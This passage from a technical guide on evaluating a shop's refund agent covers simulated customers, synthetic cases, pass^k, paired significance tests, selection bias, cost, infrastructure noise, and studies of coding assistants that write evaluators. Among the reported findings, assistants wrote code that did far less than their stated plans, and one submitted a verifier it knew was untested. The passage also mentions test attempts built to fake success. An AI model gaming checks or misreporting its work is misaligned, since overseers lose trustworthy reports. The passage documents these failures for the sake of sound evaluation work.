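Early disclosure may matter more in harder tasks. *CRAB-Bench* (Wang, Sivaraman and Li, 2026) gave agents service tasks with thousands of misleading options. Replacing cooperative customers with more realistic ones reduced success by up to 57%, and the way customers disclosed information had the largest effect.

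When choosing between variants, it matters most that a simulator affects them equally. Most of these studies focused on how a simulator changes one agent's score, so they provide little evidence on this. Kim and colleagues did compare five models, and found that the top-ranked one depended on how users specified and developed their requests. If the shop's prompt variant always asks for identity details and the tool variant often doesn't, a simulated customer who volunteers those details would hide the difference.

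Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. The shop's staff could play the customer in the ten cases above in an afternoon. The developer should also read some of the simulated conversations to check whether the customer reveals information too early. If the customer broke the instructions in a trial, the developer should discard and rerun it, whether or not the agent passed.

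### Machine-written cases

A language model can write hundreds of test cases in minutes, and developers often use such cases when real records are scarce or private. Generated cases are useful for comparing the variants only if they produce the same ranking as real cases would.

van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, tested this on systems that look up documents and answer questions from them. They ranked the systems once with human questions and once with questions written by GPT-4o. When the systems differed in how many documents they retrieved, the two rankings mostly agreed. When the systems used different language models, the rankings often disagreed, and some were partly reversed. The machine-written questions were more specific than real users' questions in most of the datasets, and the systems found them easier. The study compared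 only four or five systems at a time, so it can't say precisely how often rankings fail.

One cause may be that queries written by a model favour systems based on that model. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) found that search systems based on GPT-4 did better when GPT-4 had written the queries. Like the bias of LLM graders towards their own model family, this matters to the shop only if the shop is comparing models.

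Other results are more encouraging. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), questions that one model wrote from documents ranked other models in much the same order as human-written questions did, with a rank correlation of 0.923 (1 would mean the same order). *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) reports equivalent results on two core measures for 282 synthetic cases and 27 natural ones. With so few natural cases, it used a wide equivalence margin of 0.2, and most differences between two variants of a refund agent would be smaller than that.

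These studies mainly tested question answering and search. For agents that call tools, *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026) measured whether synthetic cases are valid, resemble real ones and cover enough variety. A set of cases can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. In one experiment, the synthetic cases ranked three agents correctly even though the patterns of tool use in those cases had drifted from the real data. The agents ran on models of very different sizes, so the ranking was probably easy to preserve. Comparing two prompts for the same model would be a harder test.

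In another experiment, they replaced keywords in existing cases, for example changing "art" to "sporting" in a request for tourist attractions. This increased variety, but the share of valid cases fell to 82%, because a sports request could still lead to a question about museums. The shop would make the same mistake if a model changed "last week" to "two months ago" in the customer's message but did not update the delivery date in the database.

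The safest way to use a model here is to have it reword cases whose correct outcome a person has already decided. A model can also suggest new situations, but someone who knows the policy should decide the correct outcome of each.

### What coverage can show

With 50 cases, it becomes hard to see which parts of the policy are untested. In *Skill Coverage*, Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) measure this for skills, reusable documents that tell an agent how to do a type of task. They turn each instruction into a constraint of the form "when this happens, the agent shall do that". A trial covers a constraint if the "when" part occurs, whether the agent then does what it should (a pass) or not (a fail).

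They applied this to SkillsBench, a benchmark with 87 tasks and 202 skill documents. Depending on the agent, the trials covered only 38.7% to 45.5% of the constraints. The weakest of the five agents completed 33% of its tasks and covered 43.7% of the constraints, while Claude Code with Opus 4.7 completed 52.9% and covered 38.7%. An agent can therefore score well even when most of the instructions go untested. A language model labeled the coverage and agreed with people in 88.6% of sampled cases, so small differences in coverage between agents mean little.

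Each constraint that the shop's trials leave uncovered needs at least one test case. For example, the escalation rule is uncovered if no trial involves an order above $100. But tests that cover every rule can still miss errors. A $400 order and a $100.01 order both cover the escalation rule, but only the $100.01 order would catch an agent that rounds to the nearest dollar. The ten cases above cover all five of the shop's rules, but none combines a late request with an expensive order. Measuring coverage also can't reveal a rule that the shop forgot to write.

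### When a suite stops being useful for comparison

A suite is saturated when the agent passes every solvable case. If both variants always pass the plain refund, that case no longer helps the developer choose between them. Progress is also harder to see when scores are near the top, because only the hardest cases remain and a large improvement adds just a few points. Anthropic reports that Qodo, a code review company, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its tests had the model write code in a single attempt and didn't capture the gains on longer tasks. Qodo then built tests in which the model worked as an agent, which showed its progress more clearly.

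The shop can look for harder cases in live transcripts and in combinations of rules. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model of past results can predict how hard a new coding task will be from its description, reference solution and tests. This is useful when a full run costs hundreds of dollars, but a refund case costs so little that the shop can run it to see how hard it is.

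The developer should keep the saturated cases. Anthropic moves them into a regression suite, which checks whether the agent can still do what it used to do. The agent should pass nearly every time. The shop would run this suite after every change to the prompt, tools or model. If a new description of `issue_refund` helps with late requests but the agent starts failing the plain refund, the developer will see the failure in the regression suite before a customer runs into it.

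## Comparing prompt and tool variants

Suppose the shop has 40 test cases and runs each variant once on every case. The prompt variant passes 28 and the tool variant passes 32, a lead of 10 percentage points. The tool variant may be better, or the lead may be due to chance. Before working out which, the developer has to decide what the score should measure.

### pass@k and pass^k

The usual score is the share of cases that an agent passes on a single attempt, known as pass@1. Two other scores cover several attempts at the same case:

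- **pass@k** is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- **pass^k** is the probability that all k attempts succeed.

The first section's example was an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Over three independent attempts, its scores are:

```
pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%
pass^3 = 0.75³ ≈ 42%
```

Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents that customers rely on. A programmer can ask a coding assistant for three versions of a function, run the tests and keep one that passes. The shop can't pay a refund three times and keep the best attempt, so pass^k suits it better. The shop should still report pass@1, because that estimates the share of customers who get the right result.

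The developer can't calculate pass^k by raising the average pass rate to the power k, because cases differ in difficulty. Two agents could both average 75% on the 40 cases. If one always passes the same 30 cases and always fails the other ten, its pass^3 is 75%. If the other has a 75% chance of passing each case, its pass^3 is 42%. The shop could have staff handle the ten cases the first agent fails, but it couldn't predict which cases the second agent would fail.

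Real agents fall between these extremes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested an agent that solved 63.5% of its coding tasks on a single attempt. It solved 49.1% of them five times out of five, whereas 0.635⁵ is only 10%. To estimate these scores for one case with *m* trials and *c* passes, they use:

```
pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)
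```

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from m. A case with four passes in five trials has a pass^3 of 4/10, or 40%. The suite's score is the average over its cases.

### The same cases for both variants

If each variant had its own 40 cases, the tool variant might lead only because its cases were easier. When both attempt the same cases, the developer can compare them case by case:

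| | Tool variant passes | Tool variant fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt variant passes** | 26 | 2 |
| **Prompt variant fails** | 6 | 6 |

The variants got the same result in 32 cases, so only the eight cases where they differed are evidence of which is better. The tool variant did better in six of those and worse in two.

McNemar's exact test asks how often chance alone would split eight disagreements this unevenly. If the variants were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss:

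```
p = 2 × (C(8,0) + C(8,1) + C(8,2)) / 2⁸
  = 2 × (1 + 8 + 28) / 256
  ≈ 0.29
```

If the two variants were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 6–2, in either direction, would occur 29% of the time. That is well above the usual 5% threshold, so the result is only weak evidence that the tool variant is better, and it is also weak evidence that the two are equal. A rough 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 3.5 points in the prompt variant's favour to 23.5 points in the tool variant's.

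A small suite limits what this test can detect. As *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) points out, the p-value can't fall below 0.05 with fewer than six disagreements, and six are enough only if they all favor the same variant. The smallest gap the test can detect is therefore 10 percentage points on that paper's 60 tasks and 15 on the shop's 40.

Even so, pairing is much more efficient than using separate cases. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) reanalysed 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard. The usual formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test.

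The test measures only the net direction, so it can miss changes that cancel out, as *Instability Floors* (2026) found in simulations. If the tool variant fixed five late requests and broke five plain refunds, p would be 1, although the two variants would treat customers very differently. The developer should therefore read both transcripts for every case where the variants disagree, which means 16 transcripts in this comparison.

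### How many cases the shop needs

The number depends on how large a difference the shop wants to detect and how often the variants disagree. Kotawala gives an approximate formula for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the 5% threshold:

```
cases ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (gains + losses − (gains − losses)²) / (gains − losses)²
```

Suppose the tool variant would gain 15% of cases and lose 5% over all the requests the shop might receive. The formula gives 149 cases. The table uses a slightly more refined version, which gives about 155. McNemar's exact test needs somewhat more cases because it is slightly stricter than either approximation.

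| True gains | True losses | Net improvement | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 5% | 30 points | about 32 |
| 10% | 0% | 10 points | about 76 |
| 15% | 5% | 10 points | about 155 |
| 25% | 15% | 10 points | about 312 |
| 6% | 4% | 2 points | about 1,960 |

With only 40 cases, the shop would detect the improvement in the third row about 17% of the time. Anthropic's suggested 20 to 50 cases would be enough only in the first row. The middle rows have the same net improvement but need very different numbers of cases. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) notes that, in its own experiments, variants that rarely disagree are easier to tell apart. A small edit to one tool description may therefore need fewer cases than a complete rewrite that produces the same gain.

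These figures assume a perfect grader, so a real suite needs more cases.

### Repeated trials are not new cases

Running 40 cases five times each produces 200 trials, but these shouldn't be treated as 200 cases. Repeating trials is still useful because an agent's results vary from run to run. Bjarnason and colleagues ran 12 agent configurations ten times each on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a configuration's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes the model choose its most likely next token each time, didn't remove the variation.

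Small differences early in a run can determine the result. In two runs at temperature 0, a model working on a bug wrote the same first 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

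Results for single tool calls vary less from run to run. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, gave three models 150 one-step requests, ten times each at temperature 0. Between 0.7% and 2.7% of requests passed on some runs and failed on others. The refund agent takes more steps and talks to a simulated customer whose replies also vary, so its results will probably vary more.

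However, repeating a trial reduces only this run-to-run noise. The other source of error is the choice of cases. Another 40 refund requests, equally realistic, might have suited the prompt variant better. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two:

```
(standard error)² = (case variance + run variance / trials per case) / number of cases
```

More trials per case shrink only the run variance, while more cases shrink both. In the 40-case example, the two variances for the gap between the variants add up to 0.19. If each contributes half, the shop gets these results:

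| Design | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|
| 40 cases, one trial each | 6.9 points |
| 40 cases, five trials each | 5.3 points |
| 40 cases, unlimited trials | 4.9 points |
| 200 cases, one trial each | 3.1 points |

A developer who counted five trials of each of 40 cases as 200 separate cases would report an error of 3.1 points when the true figure is 5.3.

In the first section's comparison, each variant attempted 30 cases five times, and the tool variant passed 129 trials to the prompt variant's 120. All nine extra passes could have come from two cases, one going from no passes to five and the other from none to four. The evidence would then rest on two customers' requests. The developer should average the five trials within each case, then compare the 30 pairs of averages. A program can estimate a confidence interval by repeatedly drawing 30 cases at random from the suite, with replacement,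 and recalculating the gap each time. It has to draw each case with all its trials, because drawing single trials would understate the uncertainty, as *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026) notes for its own repeated questions.

Repeating trials is still often worth the money. When Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, run-to-run noise was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with separate samples had to differ by about 11 points to reach the 5% threshold. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and pairing and averaging over repeats reduced it to between 2 and 4. New refund cases take staff time to write, while another trial costs a few cents, so it makes sense for a shop to do some of both.

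The comparison also depends on whether the shop cares about these particular cases or about customers in general. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that about nine runs per agent would detect a 2-point difference, and 36 runs a 1-point difference. Those figures apply to a fixed set of 500 tasks and ignore the noise from choosing those tasks, so they would suit the shop's regression suite, whose cases are also fixed.

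Even many runs on a single task may not settle a ranking. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker pairing ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ranking the agents reliably would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Three runs were enough, however, to get a better program by keeping the best one that followed the rules.

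### The best of 20 variants

So far the shop has compared two variants. Prompts are cheap to write, though, and a developer may soon have 20. Suppose all 20 are equally good, with a true pass rate of 70%, and their scores on 40 cases vary independently. Each score has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 40), or about 7.2 points. The highest of 20 such scores lies on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the true rate:

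```
0.70 + 1.87 × 0.072 ≈ 83%
```

The developer would see a variant that scores 83%, 13 points above its true rate, although it is no better than the other 19. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it shrinks with more cases. On 400 cases, the best of the 20 would score about 74% on average.

Scores on shared cases don't vary independently. If the suite has many hard cases, all 20 scores fall together. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) splits the error into a part that all the candidates share and a part specific to each one. The shared part moves every score equally, so it doesn't affect which candidate wins, and only the specific part inflates the winner's lead. If half of the variance in the shop's example were shared, the best of the 20 would average about 80%. Sharing cases therefore reduces the inflation but doesn't remove it, and an unusually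 easy or hard suite can still make the winner's score wrong.

Hu and Tang also measured the effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions for classification and maths tasks. In every round, the models kept whichever version scored best on the same small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on that set than on other questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Reusing the questions for many rounds causes overfitting on top of the luck in any single selection, so the shop should expect a smaller gap if it chooses only once.

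*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found smaller gaps in a search for better prompts. On maths and law questions, the winning prompt's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the paper's reference value. Part of that gap isn't luck, because the reference value averages over all the shortlisted prompts instead of taking the best one.

The remedy is to test the winner on held-out cases, which nobody has used to write or choose variants. The shop could pick the best of its 20 variants on the first 40 cases, then run that variant and the current agent on fresh ones. The second comparison involves only two variants chosen in advance, so the ordinary paired test is valid again. The held-out set also has to be large enough to give a precise estimate. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused questions removed the average bias from a measured gain, but a single estimate was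 still off by about 6 points. If the developer picks another variant because the winner failed on the fresh cases, those cases are no longer held out.

### Separating the prompt from the tool descriptions

The two variants differ in both their prompts and their tool descriptions. If the tool variant wins, the developer can conclude that its prompt and tool descriptions work better together than the other variant's. But the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributes, or whether the rules should go in both the prompt and the tool descriptions.

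A factorial design, which tests every combination, would answer those questions. It needs two more variants, one with the rules in both places and one with the rules in neither. Suppose the pass rates are:

| | Plain tool descriptions | Rules in tool descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain prompt** | 45% | 86% |
| **Rules in prompt** | 80% | 87% |

Rules in the tool descriptions add 41 points when the prompt is plain but only 7 when the prompt already contains them. The effect of one change depends on the other, which is called an interaction. Here the agent mostly needs to see the rules once. The shop would probably choose the tool variant over the version with both, because two copies of a policy can become inconsistent when somebody edits only one.

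An interaction is a difference between two differences, so detecting it takes about twice as many cases as detecting a single difference of the same size. With a modest suite, the shop can detect the 34-point interaction in this example, but not a 5-point one.

The developer should also keep the wording of each rule as similar as possible in both places. Otherwise, a difference in scores could come from the phrasing of a rule rather than its position. Chen and colleagues measured the effect of phrasing alone by making tiny edits to users' requests, such as removing extra spaces or adding a neutral label, while leaving the tool descriptions unchanged. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the average score stayed between 80% and 82%, but their figures imply that the largest difference in wording changed about 4% of individual results. To check that a result doesn't depend on one phrasing, the developer can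 write two or three versions of each variant and see whether the same placement scores higher each time.

The rules may not all belong in the same place. "Call only after verify_identity returns a match" concerns a single tool, while "Tell the customer the amount" concerns the conversation. Five rules with two possible positions each make 32 combinations, too many to test on 40 cases. Instead, the developer can use the pass rate for each constraint to decide which rules to move. If the agent often omits the amount with the tool variant but never skips the identity check, the developer can move only the rule about the amount to the prompt and test the result on fresh cases.

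The same design works for the model and the agent harness. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge and colleagues treat an agent's ability as the sum of one number for its model and another for its harness, which lets them predict results for untested combinations. But a sum can't represent interactions between model and harness, and some are large. On CORE-Bench, switching to Claude Code helped Claude Opus 4.5 but hurt Claude Opus 4.1. In the flight-delay study, a larger model improved one agent's results more than twice as much as the others'. A shop that changes its model should therefore compare its prompts again.

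### Cost and speed

If two variants pass about equally often, the shop can choose the cheaper or faster one. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends reporting the cost in dollars per attempt and per verified success. Token counts alone aren't comparable, because models divide text differently and providers charge different prices. For example, if the prompt variant costs 4 cents per attempt and passes 80% of the time, and the tool variant costs 6 cents and passes 86% of the time, each success costs 5 cents with the prompt variant and about 7 cents with the tool variant.

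For a refund agent, cost per success leaves out the largest expense, which is refunds paid by mistake. One wrongly paid $64 refund costs as much as a thousand of the tool variant's trials. The shop should set a minimum standard for correctness and compare costs only among the variants that meet it. A saving of 2 cents is a poor reason to choose one variant over another if the confidence interval still includes a large difference in wrong payments.

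Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that the same job, using the same model, cost $0.08 per run with one coding agent and $1.86 with another. Most of the gap came from the prompt cache, a discount for input that the provider has recently processed. Agents resend the instructions and the conversation at every step, so missing the cache means paying full price for them each time. A developer who puts text that varies by customer, such as a name, at the start of the prompt may lose the discount for everything after it.

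Speed matters because a customer is waiting. An average can hide a few very slow conversations, so the shop could measure the share of trials that end correctly within a deadline, say two minutes. The results will quickly become outdated. *cua-speedrun* (2026) warns that its times and costs reflect conditions at the time of testing, since providers can change their speed and prices.

### Failures that the agent didn't cause

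A trial can also fail because a server crashes, the network slows down or the model's provider rejects a request. These failures can affect scores more than the differences between variants do. In *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, Anthropic changed only the computing resources available to an agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Scores differed by 6 points between the setups with the most and least resources. Allowing three times the specified resources reduced infrastructure errors from 5.8% to 2.1%.

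*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports a similar effect on the same benchmark. Removing the time and memory limits raised scores by 5 to 10 points, mostly because of a few tasks that had repeatedly timed out. Running several trials at once made the timeouts worse, because the trials shared the network connection and spent more time downloading software.

In response, Terminal-Bench now runs tasks with ample resources, then chooses limits that don't affect the score. Version 4.0 gives the agent eight hours for every task, and the best models now rarely run out of time. Under its versioning rule, any change to the agent's resources, like a change to the tasks, is a reason to rerun every trial.

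A refund agent's test results can depend on how busy the model's provider is. If the shop tests the prompt variant on a quiet morning and the tool variant on a busy afternoon, the tool variant may time out more often for reasons unrelated to its tools. The developer can avoid this by alternating the variants, so that both attempt each case within a few minutes of each other on identical machines.

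The developer also has to decide in advance which failed trials count. *Group of Skills* (2026) excludes provider outages and environment crashes but counts timeouts as failures. This rule is reasonable for the shop, because a variant that takes too many steps is partly the cause of its own timeouts. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) instead grades the state the agent left behind, and 11.8% of the timeouts it graded passed. A refund agent could likewise pay the correct amount and then run out of time before telling the customer.

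*Benchmarks as Software* found that infrastructure errors accounted for about 27% of all trials in the Terminal-Bench data it analysed. If the shop dropped such trials, some cases would have a result for only one variant and would have to be left out of the paired comparison. Rerunning the trials keeps the pairs complete. The shop should also report how many reruns each variant needed, because a variant that sends malformed requests can cause errors that look like the provider's fault.

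## What happens when a coding assistant writes the evaluator

A developer could give a coding assistant the shop's policy and ask it for an evaluator. The assistant would then have to decide what to measure and write a verifier that judges each test case correctly. Researchers have studied these two jobs separately, and assistants make different mistakes in each. Assistants tend to write too many metrics, many of them superficial, when they decide what to measure. When they write a verifier for a task someone else has chosen, its mistakes are mostly rejections of correct work.

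### Deciding what to measure

In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, published in May 2026, AWS AI Labs tested methods of generating evaluation code for 20 existing agents. The agents did jobs such as planning trips, searching for hotels and extracting diagnoses from medical documents. Each method was given 40 requests, two per agent. One was general, roughly "evaluate this agent", and the other was specific, such as checking whether the hotels match the customer's dates, location and amenities.

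The researchers compared five methods, using two Claude models from 2025. One method put everything into a single prompt. The other four, including the researchers' own system, EvalAgent, ran the model in Claude Code, where it could read files, run programs and search the web.

The main measure was Eval@1, the share of requests for which the generated code ran without errors and gave meaningful results the first time. Code failed this test if it gave every transcript the same score, graded invented data instead of the agent's transcripts, or treated the agent's own answers as the correct ones.

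| Method | What the model had | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | Source code and transcripts, no tools | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Source code only | Claude Code, no transcripts | 45.0% | 60.0% |
| Direct | Claude Code, source code and transcripts | 17.5% | 35.0% |
| Plan, then code | The same, with a planning stage | 32.5% | 30.0% |
| EvalAgent | The same, with a planning stage and expert guidance | 62.5% | 65.0% |

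The source-only method looks better than it is, because its code didn't do the difficult work of parsing transcripts, and some of it ran on small stand-ins instead of real agent behaviour. An LLM judge preferred evaluators written with transcripts about three-quarters of the time.

Without guidance, the assistants also wrote far too much. For the general requests, the plan-then-code method with Sonnet averaged 12 metrics, nearly nine files and 1,902 lines of code per agent, while EvalAgent averaged between one and two metrics, two files and 289 lines. The extra metrics often counted tokens or measured delays, which doesn't show whether the agent did its job. For 11 of the 20 agents, the plan-then-code method also wrote a report generator that nothing used.

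The code often did something much simpler than the plan specified. For a career adviser, the assistant wrote a 1,031-line plan that called for experts to rate answers from 1 to 5, but the code only looked for keywords. For a trip planner, the code counted matches with 30 action verbs, so "the museum was closed" scored as well as a detailed plan for a visit. Keyword counting appeared in 20% of EvalAgent's evaluators and in 35% to 75% of those from the four other methods. An assistant could also plan a careful judgment for the shop's courtesy grader and then write code that counts how often the agent writes "sorry", and a developer who read only the plan would approve the grader.

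EvalAgent adds three things to Claude Code:

- **Written instructions** tell the assistant to choose two to four metrics that each capture something different, to write a minimal version first and to follow the plan without adding to it.
- **Templates and sample code** give it a structure for the plan and the report, and working code for reading transcripts.
- **Current documentation** lets it look up how a software library works today, since libraries change faster than models do.

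Without the documentation, EvalAgent's Eval@1 with Sonnet fell from 65% to 20%, partly because the code used model names in a format that no longer worked. The guidance also mattered more when the evaluator needed more metrics. With one metric, the tested methods succeeded 50% to 60% of the time. With five, the direct method fell to 30% and the plan-then-code method to 40%, while EvalAgent reached 65%.

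Nine of EvalAgent's 14 failures with Sonnet came from one missing function that a library needed by default. The researchers estimate that changing one setting would have raised Eval@1 to 87.5%.

Three human experts preferred EvalAgent's evaluators to those of the plan-then-code method in 79.5% of comparisons. But their scoring guide favoured short code and few metrics, which EvalAgent is also instructed to produce, so the guide explains some of that preference. A more serious problem for anyone comparing variants is that Eval@1 doesn't measure whether an evaluator's verdicts are right. An evaluator could run without errors, give varied scores and still wrongly fail every case where a customer returns something on day 30.

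EvalAgent also can't write an evaluator before the agent exists, because it starts from the agent's source code and transcripts. Its metrics could describe what the agent already does, which is the danger Anthropic warns about. The shop could instead give an assistant the policy and the tool descriptions, as Rehan's TDAD does with a written specification. The AWS study didn't test this, but it found that specific requests helped assistants without guidance. Such requests raised the direct method's average Eval@1 from 20.0% to 32.5%, while EvalAgent's hardly changed.

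### Writing a verifier for a given task

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures whether evaluators written by a coding assistant give correct verdicts. For each of 222 tasks from six agent benchmarks, the assistant received the instruction and environment that an agent would receive. It then had to write a program that returns pass or fail for any attempt at the task, without seeing the benchmark's own verifier or a reference solution.

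The researchers then ran each program on hidden attempts, 4,993 in all. Of these, 1,566 were correct, including reference solutions, versions with a different format and solutions that took another route. The other 3,427 were wrong. Some were incomplete, some had one wrong value, and 798 tried to trick the verifier, for example by faking signs of success. Six checks on the tasks and labels, which the next section describes, removed another 45 tasks from the benchmark.

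All 19 models were better at rejecting wrong attempts than at accepting correct ones. Their TPR ranged from 21.1% to 70.2%, and their TNR from 79.2% to 96.3%. In the common agent harness, GPT-6-astra had the best overall result, with a TPR of 67.4% and a TNR of 94.6%. That gives a Youden's J of 0.62, close to the 0.65 of the LLM grader in the earlier worked example. Claude Opus 4.8 did slightly better in Claude Code, with a J of 0.66.

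The type of task mattered a great deal:

| What the verifier checks | Tasks | Average TPR | Average TNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and their arguments | 95 | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| Interactions or the resulting state | 80 | 27.7% | 85.2% |
| Changes to software | 47 | 40.2% | 90.6% |

The refund cases belong in the middle row, where every model accepted fewer than half of the correct attempts. The shop's task is easier than many of these tasks, since its agent has only four tools and its developer can supply a reference solution. Even so, the result is a reason to distrust a verifier that an assistant wrote alone.

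In the records of nine models, verifiers that rejected everything produced 87.9% to 96.0% of all false rejections. In one set of runs with GPT-6-astra, 131 of the 222 verifiers accepted every correct attempt, 22 accepted some and 69 accepted none. Running one correct solution through each verifier would have exposed at least 69 of the 91 that wrongly rejected correct attempts.

On state tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's verifiers accepted none of the attempts designed to trick them, but only 23.0% of the correct ones. A developer who tested these verifiers only on wrong attempts would not notice the problem.

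Suppose an assistant writes verifiers for the shop's 40 cases, and 13 of the verifiers reject everything. Both variants will fail those 13 cases every time. If the prompt variant really completes 70% of every type of case and the tool variant 80%, they will score about 47% and 54%. The tool variant still leads, but by less than 7 points instead of 10, and the developer is effectively comparing the variants on 27 cases.

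### Why the assistant's own tests missed the error

A banking task from τ²-bench shows how a verifier can reject everything. The agent has to submit a card application for a customer and record a closure reason. GPT-6-astra, running in Claude Code, wrote a check to stop the agent from making unrelated changes. This is a sensible preservation constraint, but GPT-6-astra implemented it as a list of allowed tools and left out `get_user_dispute_history_7291`, a read-only tool that the task permits. All nine correct attempts used that tool, so the verifier rejected them as containing an "unrelated or unsupported mutation".

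In the refund shop, the same mistake might look like this:

```python
ALLOWED = {"verify_identity", "issue_refund", "escalate"}

def verify(before, after, calls, messages):
    if any(call.name not in ALLOWED for call in calls):
        return False          # rejects every trial that uses get_order
    ...
```

This check would fail almost every competent trial, because the agent normally has to look up the delivery date. It could also favour the worse variant. If the tool variant skipped the lookup and guessed the date in some trials, only those trials could pass.

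The assistant did test its banking verifier on an example it believed to be correct, but the test missed the error for two reasons. The example left out the same query as the list, so it couldn't have revealed the omission. The verifier also had to replay the example's actions in the banking environment, but the assistant had used all its allowed runs, so the replay was unavailable and the test returned "fail". The assistant acknowledged that it hadn't confirmed that a correct solution would pass, and submitted the verifier anyway.

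Yin and colleagues closely examined 16 faulty verifiers. In eight cases, including the one above, the assistant never saw a correct example pass. In the other eight, its examples passed because they shared the verifier's mistaken assumption. One verifier, written for a bug in the web framework Django, rejected any change to a file named `__init__.py`, although the task allowed such changes. The assistant's example passed because it fixed the bug in another file, while all four correct hidden attempts failed because they changed an `__init__.py` file.

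The useful test is a correct solution that differs from the expected one in some way the task allows. For the shop, that could be a trial that looks up the kettle order before finding the headphones. More examples like the ones already used wouldn't have helped, and neither would more wrong examples, since a wrong attempt can fail for the wrong reason. The researchers chose the 16 verifiers to explain failures they had already seen, so the even split doesn't show how common each cause is.

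Running the task can prevent some of these errors. In a retail case, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a verifier for an earbud exchange. In Claude Code, it carried out the exchange and saved the resulting database as the reference for comparison. That verifier accepted all nine correct attempts. In another agent harness, the same model couldn't run its tests and relied on an exchange it had never carried out. That verifier accepted none of the correct attempts. Both verifiers rejected all eight wrong attempts.

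Raising GPT-6-astra's reasoning setting increased its score in the common harness by only half a point. On 30 of the 32 τ²-bench tasks, the model used all 20 of its environment runs before writing any of the verifier. A developer who limits an assistant's runs should reserve some for testing the finished program.

### Better instructions for writing verifiers

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, November 2026) tries to prevent such errors by giving OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, a list of evidence, a library of rules and nine writing principles. Three of its six authors also worked on VerifierBench, so the two studies aren't entirely independent.

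The list of evidence shows the assistant what the verifier will be able to see. On τ²-bench, this is the conversation and the state of the database before and after the trial. If the database shows whether a requirement was met, the verifier must use that result, even if the conversation contradicts it. If no evidence shows whether a requirement was met, the assistant must leave it unchecked instead of inventing a substitute.

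In one banking task, the researchers deleted the tool call that recorded the customer's identity check from a successful trial. Plain OpenCode's verifier still passed the trial, because the agent had asked for a date of birth and the customer had given one. Veritas's verifier looked for the record in the database, found none, and failed the trial. The shop's tables contain no such record, so its verifier should look for a match returned by `verify_identity` and ignore anything in the conversation that merely resembles a check.

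The library contains 19,603 rules from finance, law, airlines and banking. The assistant searches it and uses only the rules that apply. In one airline task, Claude Code without Veritas's additions found that no existing booking in the cheapest fare class included a bag, and wrote a verifier that required zero bags. With the additions, it found a rule about free bags for silver members in another fare class and correctly inferred that this customer should get one.

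The library suits τ²-bench unusually well because its airline rules come from other tasks in the benchmark and its banking rules come from the titles of the benchmark's policy documents. The researchers also withheld the airline's policy from the assistant, but the shop can provide its own policy.

The nine principles, slightly shortened, are:

1. Work out the expected result from the task alone.
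2. Judge results that anyone can observe, and leave the method open.
3. Fail an attempt that does nothing, does the wrong thing or only claims success.
4. Pass a correct attempt even if it looks different from the expected one.
5. Never write a verifier that always passes or always fails, or one that hides a failed check.
6. Don't look for official answers or tests.
7. Handle missing data without crashing, and always deliver a program.
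8. Use the weakest comparison that still separates correct attempts from wrong ones.
9. Before finishing, check that the program is in the right place, loads and has the required function.

Principle 8 would have prevented the earlier mistake with "64 dollars". The verifier needs to find the right amount in the message, and it can do that without a dollar sign.

To test the system, Zhang and colleagues ran the same model, GLM-5.2, in eight agent harnesses. After removing official verdicts they found to be wrong, they used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the resulting verifiers agreed with the benchmarks' official ones, counting every missing verdict as an error.

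| Agent harness | τ²-bench | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench | TB-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veritas | 0.787 | 0.720 | 0.465 | 0.548 |
| Claude Code | 0.726 | 0.557 | 0.238 | 0.144 |
| Codex | 0.688 | 0.599 | 0.387 | 0.351 |
| OpenCode | 0.563 | 0.678 | 0.336 | 0.474 |
| Hermes | 0.287 | 0.503 | 0.087 | 0.023 |
| Pi | 0.238 | 0.693 | 0.048 | −0.201 |
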